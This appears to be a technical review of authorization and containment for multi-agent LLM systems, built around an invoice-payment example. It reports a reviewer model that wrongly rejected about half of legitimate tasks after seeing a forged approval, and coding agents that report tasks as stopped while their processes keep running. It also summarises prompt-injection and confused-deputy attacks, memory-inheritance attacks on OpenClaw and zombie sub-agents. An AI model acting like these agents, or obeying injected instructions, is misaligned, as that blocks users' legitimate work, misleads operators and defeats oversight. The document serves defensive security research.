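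In September 2026, Safin, Zisad and colleagues reported a more cautious model in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*. In their system, a researcher agent summarizes a document, a reviewer approves or rejects tasks, and an executor carries out approved tasks on a store of email records. Of the 60 tasks, 24 were unsafe. When the document contained a forged approval, the reviewer, which ran on the model Gemma 4, approved none of the unsafe tasks in three runs. But it also rejected 49% of the legitimate tasks in one setup and 59% in another, apparently because the forgery made it treat every task as suspect.

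The researchers then added a model call that removed claims of earlier approval before the reviewer read the summary. Wrongly rejected tasks fell from 49% to 7%. The reviewer now approved about one unsafe task in 24, although a separate check stopped those tasks from running. The forgeries were conspicuous, and Safin and colleagues expect subtler ones to work better.

These experiments differ too much for their rates to be compared, but together they suggest that P's model might obey R's request or become so wary that it rejects genuine invoices. The company needs a defense that doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

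### Allowing only rights that both agents hold

One such defense reduces the deputy's rights to those that the requester also has. Felt, Wang and colleagues proposed it for phones and browsers in *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011). On Android, an app that lacked a permission could sometimes get another app to use that permission on its behalf. Of the 872 apps they surveyed, 320 had notable permissions and an interface that other apps could call. They built working attacks on 5 of the 16 apps that came with the phone. For example, any app could make the Settings app turn on GPS tracking.

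Under their rule, an app that receives a message keeps only the permissions that the sender also has. If R sends P a request, the rule gives:

- P's rights before: read mailbox, read ledger, draft payments, release payments
- R's rights: read mailbox
- P's rights after: read mailbox

P can no longer release a payment, however persuasive R's message is, but it also can't read the ledger, draft a payment or give W the right to draft one. If M then sends a message, P has no rights left, because its remaining right to read the mailbox doesn't overlap with M's right to read the ledger. The rule has no way to give rights back to a running app, so P would have the results it needs to prepare the payments but no permission to act on them.

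Felt and colleagues foresaw this problem and exempted replies, so an app that asks another for information keeps its rights when it receives the answer. They acknowledged that a malicious answer could mislead the app but considered such attacks uncommon. This was a reasonable compromise for phones, but it doesn't suit sub-agents, because a child's final message to its parent is a reply. The rule would stop R from sending P an unprompted request to release a payment, but not from putting the same request in its report on the invoices.

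#### Making the rule less strict

A company could also apply the rule to replies but give R the right to draft payments, so that P would keep this right after reading R's report. Felt and colleagues call this permission bloat. R would never use the right itself, but an attacker who controlled R could use it directly.

Another option is to restore P's rights after P checks the reply. Felt and colleagues rejected this for phones because developers could restore the rights automatically every time an app hit a restriction. The risk is greater if P's model decides whether to restore them, since it has just read the reply, which may have misled it.

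The system could instead ask the user whether R and P together may perform the action. This would work for releasing a payment, which should be rare in Alice's task, but would be tedious for every ledger query.

Felt and colleagues also start a new copy of an app to handle an incoming message, so that the original keeps its rights. Similarly, P could start a copy of itself with only R's rights. The copy would read the report and fill in a form with the supplier number, amount and date. If the form had no space for free text, R's request to release a payment couldn't reach the original P, although a false amount still could.

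#### An access-control framework for agents

Ji and colleagues' defense, SEAgent, also checks who influenced an action, but it uses broad labels, whereas Felt and colleagues compare individual rights. It records the path information takes between agents, tools and databases while the system handles a request. One rule blocks any action above low sensitivity if an unverified agent appears earlier on the path. In the smart-home example, the path leads from the search agent through the smart-lock agent to the door, so SEAgent stops the door from unlocking.

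That rule would not stop R, because R is the company's own agent and would count as verified. A second rule would stop R, because it blocks paths from unfiltered outside content to tools that change something important, and R's report comes from mail that strangers can send. The same rule would probably block W's drafts, which also depend on that mail. An operator could configure SEAgent to ask Alice in such cases, but then she would again get too many questions.

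In tests on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded against SEAgent, while 39% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. These tests covered instructions hidden in tool results and, on InjecAgent, in retrieved documents. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for confused deputies and relied on the smart-home case, so the 0% figure doesn't apply to requests like R's.

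The evidence on wrongly blocked work has a similar gap. SEAgent blocked no legitimate tasks that used one or two tools and about 5% of those that used three or more, but a single agent performed all of these tasks. The tests with several agents ran without the security rules. The results therefore don't show how often the rules would block a parent from using its children's legitimate results, which is what P's operator would most need to know.

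### Sending the authority with the request

Hardy preferred to have requests carry capabilities. A capability is a token that both identifies a resource and gives its holder the right to use it, like the macaroons and Biscuit tokens described earlier. The compiler would have one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability to send for it, and knowing the file's name would not help.

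*Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability* (Karp, 2019) gives a simple test. Alice calls Bob's service and tells it to use Carol's service. If Bob can't call Carol's service with Alice's permissions, the system has a confused deputy vulnerability. In the invoice task, R calls P and names the payment system. If P has only its own token, it must use its own permissions, and the system fails the test. Karp expects some designers to respond by letting Bob log in as Alice, which would give Bob far more authority than the job needs. Giving Bob a capability for only the one action the job requires avoids this.

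If R had to include a capability for releasing payments, its request would fail because R has none. P would also keep its own rights after reading the reports from R and M. It would use Alice's authority for Alice's task and R's authority for R's requests. Miller and colleagues compare this method to labelling each key with its purpose when you receive it.

#### Where capabilities fall short

However, P already has the right to release payments, and nothing forces it to use only what R sends. Felt and colleagues raise the same objection about phone apps, where a badly written app could use its own capabilities when it should use the requester's.

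Rajani and colleagues show formally that this is a limit of capabilities in general. Capabilities prevent the attack on the compiler, where the attacker tells the deputy which file to write, but not attacks where the deputy already has the capability and the attacker influences how the deputy uses it. In one of their examples, a program copies an attacker-controlled value into a protected location. In another, the program writes either 41 or 42 there, depending on a yes-or-no value that the attacker controls. P would match the first example if it paid an amount taken from R's report, and the second if it paid because R had reported that a manager approved.

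Capabilities prevent every such attack if the deputy never starts out with a capability that the attacker wants to exploit. Rajani and colleagues consider this condition too strict for nearly all practical programs, but the company can easily meet it for the right to release payments. Alice asked P only to prepare payments, so the company can leave that right out of P's credential, and R will have no one to persuade unless another agent has it. The company can't leave out the right to draft payments, because the task depends on it.

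For rights that the task needs, Rajani and colleagues suggest tracking where each value came from. The system labels each value by the least trusted source that influenced it and refuses to write low-labeled values to protected locations. A programmer can mark exceptions. The compiler needs one because the customer's source code legitimately affects the bill, and W would need one because the payment amount has to come from the supplier's invoice.

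This works well in ordinary programs, where software can follow a value from one step to the next. In a language model, anything in the prompt may influence anything in the output. Once P has read R's report, a cautious system would have to label everything P writes as untrusted, and P would again be unable to act on legitimate results.

### Valid tokens and untrustworthy content

If R signs its report and sends a valid token with it, P can verify who issued the token, what R may do, when the token expires and whether anyone altered the report in transit. These checks don't show where R got the sentence "pay this account today". If R copied it from a stranger's email, the signature is still genuine because R did send the report.

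*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with two graphs. One shows who gave authority to whom, which in this case runs from Alice to P and from P to R. The other shows where content came from, which runs from the stranger's email to R and from R to P. The mailbox belongs in both graphs, because R needs permission to read it and strangers can send text to it. Tokens describe only the first graph, but a sound decision about a payment requires both.

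The request doesn't show whose instruction P followed, either. P sends the payment system the same request with the same credential whether Alice told it to release payment 88 or an email led it to. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that an action can be legitimate or a violation depending on whose instruction led to it, so checking the action requires knowing which input the model followed. The paper defines an ideal function that would identify that input, but says that real systems may only be able to approximate it.

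#### Testing the token and the policy separately

Safin and colleagues tested what happens when an agent with a valid token goes wrong. They replaced the reviewer with a program that approved every task without consulting the model. With no further checks, all 24 unsafe tasks ran in each of the three runs. The researchers then made the executor check both a signed, single-use token for the specific task and a separate policy on which actions are allowed on which resources before acting. No unsafe task ran, although the reviewer still approved every one.

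To find out which check was responsible, the researchers gave the false reviewer the key for signing tokens and tested each check alone. The policy stopped every unsafe task, but the token stopped none because the reviewer could sign a valid one for any task. This comparison used only one run of the 60 tasks. They didn't test attackers without the key. The token should still prevent those attackers from forging or reusing approvals.

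The 0% result also depends on how good the policy was. In the main experiment, the policy contained the correct answer for each task. The researchers repeated the test with a handwritten list of allowed actions that didn't use those answers, and the list also blocked every unsafe task. But the same team wrote both the tasks and the list. The experiment shows that an executor can enforce a good policy when the reviewer fails, but not how hard it is to write such a policy for a real company.

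If R persuades P, then P, much like the false reviewer, can present a valid credential for an action Alice never wanted. A policy enforced outside P's model that forbids every agent from releasing payments during this task would stop P from releasing one. A policy that checks only the action and the resource would still let W draft a payment to a stranger's account. To catch that, ordinary software would have to compare the account on the draft with the one the company has on file for the supplier, and send any mismatch to a person who can check it with the supplier.

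## What a compromised sub-agent can reach, and how it is stopped

A check on supplier accounts may catch a false payment, but it does not remove an attacker from R. If an attacker takes control of R's model through an email, the potential damage, or blast radius, depends on what R is allowed to do, how long it keeps that permission and which other agents act on its reports. An operator can reduce the blast radius in advance by giving R less authority, or limit it later by revoking that authority.

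### Permission-hours

A rough way to compare designs is to multiply the number of permissions by the hours they last. Suppose R either uses P's new credential or has a derived credential that lets it read the mailbox for 15 minutes.

| R's credential | Permissions | Hours | Permission-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| P's | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Derived | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The derived credential reduces the count by a factor of 128. Both figures assume that the attacker takes over R at the start. If the attack comes three hours later, P's credential has five hours left and the count is 20.

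Permission-hours measure a compromised sub-agent's opportunity to do harm, but not how much harm it could do. One minute of access to payment release could cost the company far more than eight hours of access to the ledger, even though the permission-hour count is 480 times lower. Fifteen minutes may be enough to copy every message in the mailbox. Limiting R to the invoices folder would help a great deal but would not change the count.

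The count also leaves out what R can do through P. R still reports to P, and a sub-agent with few permissions can persuade a parent with more to act for it, so R's blast radius includes whatever P does because of the report. Taking away P's right to release payments therefore shrinks R's blast radius too, even if R never had that right.

### Confining an agent that an attacker controls

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, measure blast radius by the number of actions a compromised sub-agent can perform. They assume that the attacker decides everything the agent's model outputs. A secure system must still keep the agent within the authority it received, make its token useless elsewhere and record who acted. They consider four threats:

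- An attacker gets an agent to misuse authority it legitimately holds, as with a confused deputy.
- A thief copies an agent's token and uses it from another machine.
- Injected text leads an agent to obtain or use permissions its task doesn't need.
- An attacker takes over a sub-agent that has more authority than its task requires.

From these threats they derive eight requirements and compare them with the defaults of four widely used systems. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, which are frameworks for building agents, meet none of the eight. MCP's authorization rules do better:

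| Requirement | MCP |
|---|---|
| Every agent's authority traces back to a person | Partly |
| Each delegation can only narrow authority | No |
| A token works only for the agent that received it | Partly |
| Tokens are short-lived | Yes |
| Keys change automatically | Partly |
| Revocation reaches services promptly | Partly |
| A protected log links each privileged action to its delegation chain | No |
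| Software outside the model makes access decisions | Partly |

Dantuluri and Sundi tested only LangGraph. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification for MCP. Some ratings are therefore judgments, and MCP's support for revocation is rated absent in another table in the paper. The result for the three frameworks is more solid, but less surprising because none of them is presented as an authorization system.

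The researchers then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that stands between agents and tools. At every delegation, it issues a narrower, short-lived token bound to the receiving agent. It also checks every tool call. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 with a shared bearer token, but an average of 1.5 with the broker.

Both figures follow almost directly from the design, since one token covers everything and the other covers only the task. The researchers acknowledge that the ratio also depends on how many actions they put into the environment. The more useful result is that the broker's figure would stay the same if the company added more systems, while the figure for the token that covers everything would grow with each one.

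The broker also blocked all four threats, withstood 11 attacks on its design and rejected 200,000 forged tokens. However, it can stop a confused deputy only when the misuse goes beyond what the deputy's token permits. A stolen token still worked if the attacker could also present the victim's identity, so the defense against stolen tokens depends on protecting the agent's key.

Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They have not yet tested the broker with a live model or inside any of the frameworks they reviewed.

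### Compromise through inherited memory

A narrow credential limits a child's actions but does not remove harmful instructions from its model's input. Cai and colleagues studied how such instructions spread from one agent to the agents it starts. In their model, each child has a role, a lifespan and a set of capabilities, such as starting or stopping other agents. Each child is also set to receive all of its parent's memory, a selected part of it or none. This memory includes the conversation, stored notes and configuration files.

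In this model, a secure framework must limit a child to the memory its setting allows and the tools its role needs. It must also enforce the default rule that only the direct parent or the main agent may stop a child.

The researchers assumed that an attacker already controlled one agent, such as an email assistant, and looked for ways to reach others. They found four weaknesses in OpenClaw, then compared it with Hermes and Agent Zero, two other open-source frameworks:

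| Weakness | OpenClaw | Hermes and Agent Zero |
|---|---|---|
| A child receives its parent's whole memory | Yes | No, only what the parent includes at the start |
| A child can use tools its role doesn't need | Yes | Yes, but harder to exploit |
| Later corrections don't reach a running child | Yes | Yes |
| A child can stop its siblings | Yes | No |

Hermes and Agent Zero support only sub-agents that do one task and return a result, while OpenClaw also supports sub-agents that hold continuing conversations. Cai and colleagues attribute most of the difference in weaknesses to the features that Hermes and Agent Zero lack, not to deliberate security design. If either framework adds those features, it could acquire OpenClaw's weaknesses.

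#### The attacks on OpenClaw

The researchers ran OpenClaw in a container, mostly with default settings but with command-line access turned on. To test memory inheritance, they told the main agent to read out a particular file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". The main agent then started a sub-agent whose only job was to tell jokes about history. Nobody gave the sub-agent the rule, but it read out the file when a message to it contained the word.

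In the test of tool access, a child whose initial task was unrelated ran a program disguised as an audio file and set it to start at every login. OpenClaw blocked none of the steps. In another test, a child that reported Bitcoin prices stopped a sibling that tracked those prices, only because it received a message with that instruction.

In the demonstration of outdated memory, the main agent checked that a file contained the word "SAFE". A child then overwrote the file, but the main agent still recorded it as verified. This is the weakest of the four demonstrations, because any two programs that share a file can have this problem. It does not show a child following an instruction that its parent has since deleted, though copying memory would probably cause this, since deleting text from the parent leaves the child's copy unchanged.

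The attacks also worked with models from five other companies, so switching models is unlikely to fix the problem. The researchers report that each attack succeeded, but not how often. OpenClaw has changed how it handles nested agents since the paper appeared in May 2026, so newer versions may behave differently.

#### Why a separate identity doesn't prevent this

Suppose R's report brings a stranger's hidden instruction into P's memory, and P then starts W with a copy of that memory. W has its own name and key and permission only to draft payments, but its model's input contains the stranger's instruction from the start. W's credential stops it from releasing money but not from drafting a payment to the stranger.

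If every agent copies its whole memory to its children, an instruction in P's memory reaches every agent that P and its children start afterwards. Claude Code's ordinary sub-agents are less exposed than its forks, but they can still receive the instruction if P's model includes it in their prompt. Starting W from the fixed form described earlier would mostly stop instructions from reaching it this way.

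#### Proposed defences

Cai and colleagues propose a registry that records each sub-agent's tools and capabilities when it starts and checks every later action against that record. A parent cannot register a permission it lacks, and nobody can change the record afterwards. This prevents an attacker from widening the sub-agent's permissions, but it also prevents an operator from narrowing them, so the operator can only respond to suspicious behavior by terminating the sub-agent.

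To limit what the child inherits, the framework would label each part of the parent's memory by sensitivity and give the child only the parts its role may see. The researchers leave accurate labelling to future work. Even accurate labels might not protect W, because W needs the invoice, and an instruction hidden in it would probably carry the same label.

The researchers propose a shared log to protect against outdated memory. The parent can use it to mark parts of its memory as withdrawn, and each child checks the log before it acts. This helps only once someone has found the harmful text, and a child might skip the check if its model is responsible for making it. They therefore suggest a stricter version in which the framework, not the model, checks the log before saving any change. They explain how each defence would block the corresponding attack but do not report testing the defences.

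### Revoking one agent or all of them

If R uses P's credential, the company can shut R out of the mailbox only by revoking that credential, which also stops P, M and W. An operator who knows this will interrupt the whole payment run will probably wait for stronger evidence, which gives the attacker more time. If R has a derived credential, the operator can revoke only that credential and let M finish.

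*Optional Traps* (2026) tested this kind of separate revocation in November 2026 on a group of attacking agents, each with its own signed identity. The system planted a canary, a fake credential used as bait, and any agent that used it immediately lost access. In one run, three agents lost access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the system served the bait. The system refused their 58 later requests, while other agents kept their access.

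These times mostly reflect how long the agents took to use the bait, so they don't show how quickly a company would notice an agent that never used it. In another run, a legitimate agent had the correct key but used the fake one and lost its access. If all the agents had shared one credential, that false alarm would have stopped all of them.

Revoking R doesn't remove its earlier reports from P's memory. The operator also has to find out which agents received them and restart those agents without the suspect text. If R could read its siblings' keys, the operator must replace those too.

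### How long the attacker has

An attacker can use a credential until it expires or until someone notices the attack and revokes it:

exposure time = min(remaining lifetime, detection delay + revocation delay)

Suppose the attacker takes over R at 13:00. P's credential expires at 18:00, and R's derived credential expires at 13:10. The company needs 20 minutes to notice the attack and another two to revoke the credential.

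| R's credential | If the company notices | If nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| P's | 22 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Derived | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

If the company detects the attack, the attacker gets about 1.5 permission-hours with P's credential and 0.17 with the derived credential, which expires before anyone could revoke it. Faster detection would shorten the exposure under both designs, but if nobody detects the attack, only expiry limits it.

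In *AI Security*, Kolhe (2026) reports that OAuth tokens stolen from the Salesloft Drift chat agent exposed more than 700 companies in ten days. Drift was a service with access to many customers' systems, so the breach did not involve a parent agent and its sub-agents. Tokens that expired within minutes would probably have limited the damage, unless the attackers could also renew them.

#### Expiry and renewal

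Short lifetimes can replace revocation only if the issuer can refuse to renew a credential. A design published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gives each token a default lifetime of five minutes and limits how often an agent can renew it. If R could renew its token eleven times, an undetected attacker could still have an hour of access. The remaining lifetime in the formula must therefore include every renewal the issuer would grant automatically.

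Frequent renewal also creates work. Twenty children with five-minute tokens need 240 tokens an hour, and a failure at the issuer would stop all of them within five minutes. This seems acceptable for W, which can draft payments, but a child that only reads public exchange rates could safely have a longer-lived token.

#### Getting the revocation to the service

A mailbox that checks only a token's signature and expiry date will accept a revoked token. To reject one, it has to check each token with the issuer, receive notice of the revocation, or require something that the revoked agent no longer has.

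*Agent Authenticator* (2026) takes the last approach. A separate component holds the agent's keys in secure hardware and receives security events through the OpenID Shared Signals standard. When the company's identity provider revokes an agent, the component destroys its keys. The agent's access tokens require those keys, so the tokens stop working at every service that checks for the keys.

### Revoking a whole branch

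Revoking M should usually stop C too, because an attacker who controlled M could otherwise start a child and continue the attack through it. Revocation that spreads from a parent to its descendants is called cascading revocation. Zou and colleagues list the lack of it as one cause of delegation abuse, and Dantuluri and Sundi's broker supports it by rejecting any token descended from a revoked one.

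*L3M* (2026) describes a runtime that does this for whole agents. When it retires an agent, it removes the agent's authority and retires all its descendants, starting with the deepest, so that no child is left running without a parent. But an attacker who controlled M could start a replacement for C after C is retired but before M is, so the runtime should first block new children in the branch.

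#### When a child has two parents

A simple cascade stops too many agents when a child works for more than one parent. Suppose C looks up exchange rates for both M and W, and the company ends M's part of the task. Stopping everything below M would stop C, although W still needs it.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose revoking only the agents that lose every path of authority from the original source. If G is the graph of delegations and e is the one that the company withdraws, then:

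agents to revoke = reach(G) ∖ reach(G without e)

Here reach(G) is the set of agents to which there is a path from the source. Withdrawing P's delegation to M removes M from this set but leaves C in it, because P still has a path to C through W.

When the company withdraws several delegations at once, it must calculate their effect together. If it withdraws only one of the delegations to C, whether M's or W's, C still has its path through the other. A system that calculated each withdrawal separately and combined the answers would therefore leave C running after the company had withdrawn both.

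The researchers ran 25 combinations of workflows and inputs on LangGraph, 20 times each. Thirteen of the combinations had child agents with more than one parent. In 320 cases, a simple cascade would have revoked a shared child that still had another valid path, and the new rule preserved the child in every case. Shared children are easy to produce in an ordinary framework, though this test doesn't measure how common they are in practice.

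The rule works well when a company no longer needs a delegation, but less well when an attacker has controlled the parent. M wrote C's first prompt and may have put harmful instructions in it. C would keep its authority through W, but it would also keep those instructions. Liu and colleagues note that a stolen key can call for revoking an agent entirely. The company should likewise revoke C entirely and let W start a new currency checker.

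### Sub-agents that outlive their parents

Stopping the parent's process does not automatically revoke its children's credentials. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that starts 50 sub-agents to repair a company's software. The assistant begins to introduce security flaws, and the operator shuts it down. Its sub-agents have tokens that last an hour, so they can still change and release code. Deochake uses the term "zombie agent" for a child that can still authenticate after its parent has been revoked.

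A sub-agent can also keep running after its parent ends for ordinary reasons, as when M finishes while C is still waiting for an exchange rate. The company needs to distinguish such a sub-agent from one that keeps running after an emergency stop.

#### Credentials that depend on a running parent

Deochake proposes that a parent regularly sign a short message, called a heartbeat. A child must include a recent heartbeat whenever it authenticates to a service. The service needs only the parent's public key and a clock to check the heartbeat, so it can detect that the parent has stopped even without a connection to the issuer.

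With a heartbeat every 10 seconds, children lose access within 40 seconds of the parent stopping, if the clocks roughly agree. This is 90 times faster than waiting for a one-hour token to expire. In a test with 49 agents on four levels, shutdown spread through the whole tree within the expected time.

The method depends on someone stopping the parent. A compromised parent that is still running can keep sending heartbeats, and an attacker who steals its signing key can produce them elsewhere. The operator would then have to tell every service to reject the key. Deochake keeps the key in protected hardware to make it harder to steal.

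If a lost connection keeps P from delivering its heartbeats, its children lose access just as they would in a shutdown, even though nobody has revoked them. C would also lose access if M finished first, unless another agent could take over as its parent. All of P's children depend on the same heartbeat, so ending it stops R, M and W together. This makes it a good emergency stop for the whole task, but it can't remove R alone.

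#### Time limits in agent frameworks

Time limits can reduce the number of child agents left running after their parent stops. *EffGen* (2026) describes a framework for small language models that gives a child half of its parent's time limit by default. This works if the child starts early, but if a parent has 60 minutes and starts a child after 40, a 30-minute limit would let the child run ten minutes longer than its parent. The child's limit should be no longer than the parent's remaining time.

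EffGen also releases a child's memory, open files and connections when the child finishes. A token issued to the child would still work until it expired or someone revoked it, so cleanup has to include revoking the child's credentials.

A stop command may not end the process. In their tests of coding agents, Li and colleagues found that a task's identifier can refer to a wrapper around the running process instead of the process itself, so the coding agent can report that the task has stopped while the process continues. An operator should check with the operating system, or remove the child's container, before assuming that the process has ended.

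### Actions already under way

An operator may stop a child just after it has sent a request, and the request may still take effect. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested this on six open-source frameworks, using small programs with no language model. In all six, at least one kind of action took effect after the framework reported that the run was cancelled. For W, a payment draft could appear after Alice has received confirmation of the cancellation.

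Whether a tool stopped depended on how it ran. Tools that Python could interrupt stopped cleanly in three of the five Python frameworks, while tools that ran in a separate worker thread finished their action in all five. Khan's programs show that late actions are possible but not how often they happen in real use. Each case also involved only an action that had already started.

Pausing an agent to investigate can also be unreliable. Five of the frameworks can wait for a person's approval before an action, but in all five, the wait held up only that action, and another action in the same step went ahead. An operator who pauses R therefore can't assume that W has paused too.

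Khan's solution is a separate gate that every outside action must pass through. Once a run is cancelled, the gate blocks its remaining actions, even if the framework still attempts them. It blocked all the violations Khan had measured and added about one millisecond to each write. The gate would not stop a tool that could reach the payment system without passing through it.

#### Scheduled work

Some actions wait in another system for hours. Suppose W has scheduled a payment draft for midnight, and the payment system has accepted the job. At 18:00 the operator cancels W, revokes its token and confirms that its process has ended. The payment system can still create the draft at midnight if it checked W's permission only when it accepted the job.

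*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a block at each service that could still carry out the task's work. The issuer first stops creating new authority for the task. Each service then refuses further actions under the old authority and accounts for those it has already accepted. Work that another valid source has independently authorized can continue.

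In a small test suite, a scheduled action still took effect in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only ended its authority at the issuer. It did not take effect in the two runs that also blocked it at the service. The tests used no outside providers, so they support the method's logic but don't show how easily real services could adopt it.

The method has three possible results: the task has no remaining authority, it still has some, or the operator can't tell. The last result is likely if a service can neither block old work nor report what it has accepted. Alice's company should then treat the task as possibly active, even if every request to stop it has succeeded. For payments, the company could avoid much of the problem by requiring the payment system to recheck W's permission at midnight.

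### Passing warnings along the chain

Revocation is a drastic response to weak evidence, such as one unusual request. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) proposes temporarily restricting an agent when a security event affects another agent in its delegation chain. The design keeps an agent's original permissions separate from its current ones. A warning can reduce the current permissions and a recovery can restore them, but they can never exceed the original ones.

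If P shows signs of compromise, the system can restrict M and C even though their credentials are still valid. If C takes in suspicious content, the system can reassess the work that M and P base on that content without treating M or P as compromised in all their other tasks.

A branch can be in normal, restricted or jail mode. Jail mode allows few actions or none. At each request, software outside the model allows an action only if it is within the agent's original permissions, the branch's mode permits it, and the current state of the relevant agents doesn't rule it out.

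In the paper's worked example, a user delegates to a first agent, which delegates to a second, which delegates to a third. The third agent may read and write a resource. Under the policy, the first agent's state affects only the third agent's permission to write.

| Situation | What the third agent may do |
|---|---|
| All agents are normal | Read and write |
| The first agent's security has weakened | Read only |
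| The first agent's status is missing or out of date | Not write |
| The third agent has taken in untrusted content | Not write, because its branch is in jail mode |
| The security of an agent outside the chain has weakened | Read and write |

The rule for missing information prevents an attacker from hiding a warning by blocking it, but it also means that a failed monitoring system could stop legitimate payments. The false alarm in the *Optional Traps* experiment shows why temporary restrictions are useful, since restoring a legitimate agent's permissions would be easier than replacing the agent and repeating its work.

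Khan and Syed present a design and a set of logical properties, but no experiments. The system doesn't detect attacks, undo completed actions or cancel requests already under way. Jail mode only restricts permissions unless the operator also moves the agent into an isolated environment. Somebody must decide which events matter for which actions, and a poor choice could block most of the task or miss the attack.

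Warnings in this design also follow the chain of delegation, but harmful text can spread outside it. When R reads a malicious email, a warning can reach P because P delegated work to R. The warning doesn't directly restrict M, which is neither above nor below R in the chain, even though P copied R's list of invoices into M's prompt. To contain the attack, the company would also need a record of which agents had received R's output, so it could restrict M and W.

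## Sub-agents on another vendor's platform

Alice's company can restrict R, M and W because they run on its own systems. It has much less control over C, the currency checker, which runs on another vendor's platform. So far C has needed no access to company data, because M could send it an amount, a currency and a date. Suppose the company has agreed fixed exchange rates with some suppliers and keeps those rates in one table of its ledger. C would then have to read that table, and the company would have to decide whether to give ledger access to an agent it doesn't run.

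### Why the company's issuer can't simply name C

The company's issuer could sign a credential for `spiffe://example.com/p41/m2/c1` and send it to the vendor, and the ledger would accept it. But the credential would prove only that someone at the vendor has C's private key. When the issuer names M, the company's platform can check which program is running and which process started it. It can't check either of these for C, because the vendor controls the machine. The vendor also controls C's private key and could let any other program sign with it.

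The name would also be useless on the vendor's side, because the vendor's services accept identities from the vendor's own issuer and `example.com` is outside their trust domain. To use the vendor's exchange-rate feed, C needs an identity that the vendor recognizes.

### Two directions of access

C therefore acts in two trust domains. The company should decide what C may do when it calls back into the company's domain to read the ledger, because the company owns that data. The vendor should decide what C may do when it reads the rate feed in the vendor's domain, where C is hosted.

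The rule that a child may have no more authority than its parent works only for the ledger. M needs C's help because M has no access to the vendor's feed, so the vendor must give C a right that M lacks.

This can make C a confused deputy. If C can open every customer's saved rate history, M could name another customer's file and C might read it. The vendor has to check both that C may read such files and that Alice's company is entitled to the one M named. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) requires both checks in any system of delegation between organizations.

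### Giving C an API key

The quickest way to let C into the ledger is for an administrator to give the vendor a new API key that can read only the rates table. The ledger can check the key without relying on the vendor's identity system. The company can also revoke the key without the vendor's help.

However, a static key works for anyone who copies it, and Kasselman and colleagues reject such keys for agents.

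*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) describes platforms that run many agents for each customer. The person who creates an agent there is typically not the person who may issue credentials for the outside services it will use. In practice, nobody issues a key for each agent, so all of a customer's agents share one. If the vendor ran C and 20 other agents for Alice's company, the ledger's log would show the same account for all 21.

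### Federating the two domains

Under federation, one trust domain accepts credentials from the other's issuer. The company's administrator records the vendor's public keys, or the web address where the vendor publishes them. C then presents a credential from its host, such as one for `spiffe://vendor.example/c9f4`, and the ledger checks the signature.

The ledger now has a name for C, and the two companies share no secret. But only the vendor vouches for that name, and the credential doesn't show that C works for M or Alice. A rule that admitted everything under `vendor.example` would also admit agents that the vendor runs for other customers. If C misbehaves, the company can block its name or ask the vendor to stop renewing its credential. Rejecting the vendor's keys would cut off all the vendor's agents.

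### Carrying the ledger read through identity chaining

*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) builds on this kind of trust to carry the user's identity and the granted authority across the boundary too. In late October 2026, the draft was in the queue for publication as a proposed standard.

The procedure starts when M calls C. M gets a grant from the company's authorization server and trades it for an access token at the vendor's, so C receives a request with a token that the vendor's server issued for Alice's task. C's own read of the ledger then takes six steps in the opposite direction:

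1. C finds the authorization server that protects the ledger, here `login.example.com`. The ledger can publish this address, or the vendor can keep it on file.
2. C sends the token it received from M to the vendor's authorization server and asks for a grant addressed to the company's server.
3. The vendor's server checks the request against its policy and signs the grant.
4. C presents the grant to the company's server.
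5. The company's server checks the vendor's signature, applies its own policy and returns an access token.
6. C presents the access token to the ledger and reads the table.

The grant in step 3 could contain these fields:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.vendor.example",
  "aud": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "user-7714",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://vendor.example/c9f4" },
  "scope": "ledger.rates.read",
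  "exp": 1796464860
}
```

The specification doesn't define how a grant should represent the acting agent or its permissions. This example borrows `act` and `scope` from the token exchange standard, and the two companies would have to agree on what both terms mean.

#### What each side learns

Either server may add, change or remove fields when it issues a token or grant. The company's server could therefore replace `alice@example.com` with `user-7714` before M's call leaves the company, and change it back when C's grant arrives. It must be able to change it back, because the specification requires it to refuse a grant if it can't identify the subject. The vendor would learn that user 7714 had made several requests, but not who that was. Using a new pseudonym for each task would also hide the connection between requests.

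#### The vendor's word about Alice

In step 5 the company's server can verify that the vendor signed the grant, but not that M asked C to read the table. A compromised vendor could request ledger access under any pseudonym it had seen. It could also skip the check its server is supposed to make that C doesn't request more than its current token allows.

The company should therefore set its own limit, so that a grant from this vendor can never give more than read access to the rates table. It could also log M's outgoing calls and accept only grants that match an open task.

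#### Stolen grants and expired tokens

The grant is a bearer token, so anyone who steals it could exchange it for access to the ledger. In the specification's example, it lasts 60 seconds. Schwenkschuster and colleagues also suggest limiting each grant to one use and requiring the client to authenticate. They recommend addressing each grant to a single authorization server, because if it were addressed to several, one could present it to another.

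They advise the company's server not to give C a refresh token, because C could use it to get new access tokens and keep reading the ledger after the vendor had ended its session. Without one, C eventually has to ask the vendor for a new grant, and either side can refuse. An access token that C already has may still work until it expires.

The company's server can also tie the access token to C's key. If the vendor's server makes the request for C, it checks that C has the private key, then puts the matching public key in the grant. This protects against theft by outsiders, but the vendor can still use the token because C's private key is on the vendor's machine.

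### Grants from a shared login provider

Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, adapt identity chaining to applications that share a login provider. Suppose Alice signs in to both the ledger and the vendor's platform through her company's provider:

1. The vendor's application receives a signed statement that Alice has logged in.
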